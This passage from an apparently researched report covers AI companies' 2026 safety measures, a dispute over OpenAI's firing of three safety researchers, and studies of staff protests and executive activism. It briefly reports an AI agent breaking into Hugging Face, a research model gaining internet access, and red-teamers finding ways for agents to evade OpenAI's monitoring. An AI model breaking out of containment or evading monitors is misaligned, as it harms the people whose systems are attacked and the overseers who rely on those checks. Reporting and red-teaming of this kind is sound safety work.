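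After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump met Xi Jinping again in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but he gave no details. This is closer to what the signatories asked for than his September remarks suggested, but no public evidence connects it to their letter.

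### Pauses, and a dispute about measurement

The companies' own pauses went further than anything the government required. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause was narrow, and Nolan reports that on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

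OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a longer list of measures, taken after a second incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and says it can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

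On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up Amodei's second step. They proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. A score of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words.

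Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while building the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

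Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July letter. They are now arguing about how to design one of the tools it asked for, much as John Schulman had hoped the labs would.

| Measure | Who undertook or proposed it | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it | Still a promise at OpenAI on 8 October |
| Temporary pauses in training | OpenAI | Carried out; the September pause ended on 1 October |
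| Tighter containment and internal reviews | OpenAI | In force, by the company's own account |
| Agreed limits on capability or speed | Amodei, then Altman and Brockman | Proposed; OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the measure |
| Agreement with China | Amodei | A dialogue and a channel for incidents; no limit on speed announced |

OpenAI has temporarily given outsiders substantial access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. But they examined the system only as it stood in July, whereas in September Altman promised a permanent presence.

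### What best explains the change

The break-in and other incidents explain most of what the companies did. Amodei named the break-in as a reason, and OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack in late August, two and a half weeks before the essay. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, which made it harder to treat the attack as one company's blunder. OpenAI would probably have suspended its training after the break-in even if nobody had signed anything in July, but it is hard to imagine it doing so without the break-in.

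Coxon resigned five days before the essay, and the Associated Press noted that the executives' consensus came after his resignation. But OpenAI had already made its first pause in August, and on 6 September, the day before Coxon announced his departure, Pachocki published a post that favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Coxon more likely affected when Amodei spoke and how many people were listening than what Amodei thought.

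Electoral politics helps explain why rivals who rarely agree did so in public within nine hours. Berkowitz suggests that agreeing may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Barack Obama and Kamala Harris were demanding public oversight of AI, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. But a company seeking only political safety had good reason not to annoy the sitting president, who had scoffed at such warnings two days earlier. The executives may have been thinking about the next Congress instead.

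Money alone is a poor explanation, because the financial incentives were mixed. Anthropic was hoping to sell shares as early as October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and few companies would warn at such a time that their industry might wreck the internet. Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision looks costly, but Nolan had reported two days earlier that the share sale was already slipping towards 2027.

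The July letter's effect is the hardest to judge. It popularised the term that all the executives could accept, and it had shown them that their rivals' research chiefs were worried too. OpenAI could also see how strongly its own staff felt, since 394 of them eventually signed, 64 more than on the first day. But Musk changed his position although few if any of his staff had signed, and Anthropic had argued for a coordinated slowdown before the letter existed. The letter probably made the executives' agreement easier and quicker without causing it.

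### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

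On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. One of these, the Safety and Security Committee, can stop the release of a model. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals, and the way the company had talked about them, were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

They made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company and not use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR's access. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. Researchers can currently read much of the reasoning a model writes before it acts and check it for signs of misconduct, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI should also reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and state clearly how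 they may work with outside safety groups.

These are modest requests, and OpenAI had already publicly accepted some of them. Altman had made the promise about auditors less than a month before, and the three researchers quote Pachocki's warnings about monitoring. With no bargaining power left, the researchers could only appeal to the committees' sense of duty and remind the company of what its leaders had said.

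OpenAI reportedly answered with a memo to staff and a public statement, not a reply from the committees. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not said publicly what each researcher did.

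### What remains in dispute

The three researchers describe different situations. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

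A further allegation emerged later in the month. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit, and using them does not show what anyone wrote. Contact with Redwood was not suspicious in itself either, since OpenAI let a Redwood researcher test the monitoring system.

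Much of the disagreement is about whether there was a rule to break. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. Both could be partly right if a general rule on sensitive information existed but nobody had worked out how it applied to an auditor who needed to know a lot. The written policies and the messages would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither as evidence.

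It is also unclear whether OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics. It had endorsed the July letter, and there is no sign that it punished any of the 394 employees who signed. METR was still able to publish its unflattering report on the monitoring system three weeks after the dismissals. Private dealings with outsiders seem riskier for employees than signing a public letter that the company supports, because employees must judge what to reveal and the company decides afterwards whether they judged correctly. Whistleblower laws would probably not cover most such conversations.

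That could still frighten people who do this work. Wang wrote that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Embedded evaluators with access to the company's offices and computers would still need such people to explain where to look. If staff start to check every message with a lawyer, evaluators could learn much less, even if OpenAI keeps its promise to admit them.

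On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. They were apparently unaware that OpenAI said the pause had ended four weeks earlier.

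The lawmakers also raised an earlier case, reported by The New York Times, in which two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay had the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that the two employees were right about what better monitoring could catch.

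## What research finds about staff protest and executive statements

No published study appears to compare the effect of staff signatures with that of executives' signatures. Researchers who study staff protest mostly collect cases and interview participants to learn whether an organisation changed course, while those who study executives run experiments to learn whether a statement changed anyone's opinion. A cancelled contract can't be measured on the same scale as a small shift in a survey answer, so the results don't show which group has more influence.

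### Shared culture and scarce talent

Belfield reviewed activism by AI researchers from 2013 to 2019. He chose examples to illustrate his argument, so they are not a representative sample. He emphasised the researchers' shared culture as well as the scarcity of talent. He saw them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow. They went to the same few conferences and published on the same websites, which made it easier to agree on a demand.

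Such communities tend to persuade when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers and offer respected data, when they get involved early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought these conditions largely held for AI researchers in 2020.

Belfield's argument from scarcity favours staff against an employer, but his argument from expertise also applies to a chief executive with a research background, who can offer a government just as much of it. His paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", which Hassabis thought gave individual researchers a lot of power. In 2024 some DeepMind staff tried unsuccessfully to use that power against military work.

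Belfield also suggested that staff could act as a veto player, a party that must agree before anything can change. The US government and some company managers wanted more collaboration on military AI, but many employees did not, and he expected this to broadly continue. In 2026, Google's managers signed an agreement with the Pentagon over staff objections. This is a counterexample, although the agreement is not a contract to develop autonomous weapons, which were Belfield's main concern. He had left open whether researchers would stay united.

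There is little other academic work on AI company staff. In a position paper without new data, Reis suggests that scholars have neglected them because well-paid people who can easily change jobs seemed unlikely to become activists. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) uses Project Maven as an example of employees and journalists acting together, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022). That fits the record of the protest, but one case is not enough to determine how much each group contributed.

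### What 43 disputes have in common

Pi and colleagues drew on a wider range of cases. They began with 87 disputes from a database of AI incidents, earlier academic studies and the press. They kept those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new categories. This left 43 cases. One researcher coded them all and two others checked half each. The researchers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these after finding more sources.

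The researchers sorted outcomes into four levels: relief for individuals, a change to the AI system or its withdrawal, a wider change in policy or practice, and little or no change. They put the 2023 pause letter in the last group. In four of the fastest successes, including the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded British school-leavers in 2020, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The pause letter got plenty of publicity, but its signatories were warning about future harm and challenging the industry's main business.

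This pattern fits some of the staff letters well. Most are about harm that has not happened yet, which may be one reason so many fail. The Google walkout and the 2023 OpenAI letter were about things that had already happened to the signatories or their colleagues, and both won major concessions. But the letter supporting Timnit Gebru was also about something that had already happened to a colleague, and it failed, while the Maven letter succeeded even though it was about future harm.

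Pi and colleagues also found six ways in which organisations resist demands. They deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict who can challenge them, defend the system as the best choice, withhold information, or make small concessions and delay the rest. Air Canada, for example, denied responsibility for bad advice from its chatbot by calling it a separate legal entity. Google played down the harm of Maven in 2018 by calling the work "non-offensive". OpenAI withheld information through its old exit agreements, which silenced the people who had it.

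Campaigners can win formally and still face long delays. Disabled people in Idaho who challenged a formula for setting their care budgets won a settlement in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried it out in 2026. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Few staff letters have been backed by an organisation that could apply that pressure, though DeepMind's union campaign might become one.

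The study has limited relevance here because only a handful of the disputes it discusses are protests by employees. It also divides people into those "from below", who make demands, and those "from above", who answer them. A chief executive who signs a letter alongside staff belongs to both groups, so the study offers little guidance on joint letters such as *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Why people organise and sign

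*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) is based on interviews with 44 US tech workers who had taken part in organising. They faced increasingly insecure jobs and had few ways to hold their employers to ethical standards, and some favoured more militant tactics. The researchers openly side with the organisers and call on other academics to do the same, though this doesn't necessarily distort what the interviewees said. The interviews are better evidence of why people protest than of whether protest works, and they leave out employees who saw the same problems but never organised.

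Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories of the 2023 pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person had not read the whole letter.

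They signed anyway to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Baeza-Yates expected it to have an impact because of its main signatories. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" but that regulators would.

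This was a student project with a response rate of about a quarter, and few of the interviewees worked at a frontier AI company. Those who replied may also have had more reservations than those who did not. Even so, it is a reason not to read a signature as agreement with every sentence. Employees may also have motives that these professors did not, such as pleasing or defying a manager.

Interviews with signatories also leave out people who chose not to sign, but a survey can include them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers about Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Respondents could answer on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, or say they didn't know, whereas a petition records only support. However, the survey mentioned the employees' ethical concerns before asking the question, but not the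 Pentagon's case for the project, which may have encouraged sympathetic answers. The question was also about Google's decision rather than the protest, and a respondent could welcome the decision while thinking that employees should not try to dictate contracts.

### Experiments on chief executives

The best-known experiments concern Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, who opposed a religious freedom law in Indiana in 2015. Critics feared the law would allow businesses to discriminate against gay people. In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, Toffel and Chatterji (2019) tested how such statements affect public opinion and attitudes to the executive's company. They asked nearly 3,400 Americans whether they supported the law. Before answering, some read that unnamed people were worried about discrimination, while others read the same concern attributed to Cook, the head of an Indiana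 company or the mayor of Indianapolis.

According to the World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016), support fell to 40% whether or not the question named Cook. The argument changed people's minds, and attributing it to Cook had no measurable additional effect. If the same were true of AI, a warning would be equally persuasive from an engineer or a chief executive.

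But the experiment tested only whether Cook's name made the argument more convincing. It did not test whether the argument reached a larger audience because of him, which is one of a famous person's main advantages, since the researchers showed it to everyone. In ordinary life, many people would have heard it only because Cook made the news.

Quartz's *When Tim Cook speaks out on social issues, it helps his cause* reports that people's interest in buying Apple products rose from 2.7 to 3.02 on a five-point scale when they learned Cook's position, mainly among people who agreed with him. This shows that a public stance can be good for business. But the figures measure what people said they would buy, not what they bought, and they don't show whether Apple changed any policy.

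Legislators are a more relevant audience for letters that ask for new laws. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) reports two experiments with 514 elected local officials in the United States. In one, a randomly chosen group read that Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of more than 100 large companies, supported two police reforms. Average support for the reforms was the same among officials who read this and those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from -0.18 to 0.18 points on a five-point scale, so any average effect was probably small.

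In the other experiment, the officials imagined that a large company wanted to open a facility in their region. Some also read that its chief executive had taken positions on social issues that most local people found objectionable. Their willingness to meet the executive in private fell by 1.11 points on a five-point scale, and their willingness to campaign publicly for the facility fell by 1.14. Even among officials who liked big business, willingness to meet fell from 4.3 to 3.0. The penalty for unpopular opinions was large, but Poliquin and Hou did not test whether officials reward executives who say something popular.

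Neither result applies directly to AI. Toffel and Chatterji define this kind of activism as speaking on issues not directly related to a company's core business, which covers a Walmart executive speaking about police reform but not an Anthropic executive speaking about AI. An AI executive has relevant expertise, and Poliquin and Hou cite research showing that policymakers often turn to business leaders for information when considering legislation. But the same executive also stands to gain or lose from the rules, which could make officials more sceptical. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

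No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning about AI to a company leader, an employee and an independent scientist, then compared how much people trusted it. The nearest evidence is from surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people's trust in institutions was related to their support for AI policies, but in opposite directions for government and industry. The survey did not test whether a particular speaker could change people's views.

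### How the choice of cases can mislead

Journalists are more likely to report a staff protest that forces a company to back down than one that a manager ignores, and academics then study the protests they have read about. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources favour prominent disputes. Their 43 cases are useful for learning how disputes develop, but because of this selection bias, the proportion that succeeded cannot be taken as the success rate of protests in general.

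The bias can also distort a comparison between staff and executives. In the invented example below, 100 letters carry only staff names and 100 also carry an executive's. Ten of each kind succeed, so the executives make no difference. The press reports nine of the ten successes in each group. Because it covers famous people even when they fail, it also reports 45 of the 90 failed letters with an executive's name, but only nine of the 90 failed staff letters.

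| Signatories | Letters | True success rate | Reported successes | Reported failures | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only | 100 | 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Staff and an executive | 100 | 10% | 9 | 45 | 17% |

Press reports make staff letters look five times as successful as they really were. They also give the false impression that an executive's signature ruined a letter's chances.

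Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. An executive who can settle a matter with a phone call doesn't need a letter, so the record misses some of the easiest uses of executive influence. It also misses staff who persuade a manager before anyone drafts a petition. The public knows about the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap only because some of their colleagues talked to Bloomberg. It is hard to tell which gap is largest, so guessing at corrections would not help much.

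### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would begin with a list of letters compiled without regard to their results. *Voluntary Disclosures by Activist Shareholders* takes a similar approach, using hand-collected data on open letters from investors who demanded changes at companies. The letters were associated with share price movements, board seats and changes of strategy. This does not prove that the letters caused those changes, and the findings may not apply to employees, who usually can't vote directors out as shareholders can. But the paper shows that researchers can study open letters in bulk.

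*Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) describes Collective Action in Tech, a project that documents protests in the industry. The project would be a useful starting point for studying staff letters. Researchers would need to add failed internal petitions, perhaps by surveying current and former employees. People who did not know the outcomes would then rate how much the addressee would have to give up to meet each demand. Without these ratings, executives might seem influential merely because they sign milder letters. The researchers would also record the signatories' ranks and any threat to leave.

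The main difficulty would be finding enough letters. Suppose that 20% of staff-only letters succeed, compared with 40% of comparable letters that an executive also signed. Researchers would need about 80 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large at the usual level of statistical significance. Far fewer well-known letters have come from frontier AI companies, so the study would have to include letters from the rest of the technology industry.

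An experiment could answer part of the question sooner. The organisers of a real letter signed by both engineers and executives could send it to several hundred legislators' offices. Every office would get the same text and full list of names, but a covering note would highlight the engineers for a random half of the offices and the executives for the rest. The organisers could compare how many offices replied, agreed to a meeting or backed a bill. They would not have to invent signatories or mislead legislators. A third group, whose note highlighted no one, would show whether highlighting either kind of signatory helped at all.

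Researchers could not study a letter to an employer this way, because the letter has to persuade only one chief executive, who knows who her senior colleagues are. They would have to rely on internal documents, and those about OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 became public largely because Musk sued.
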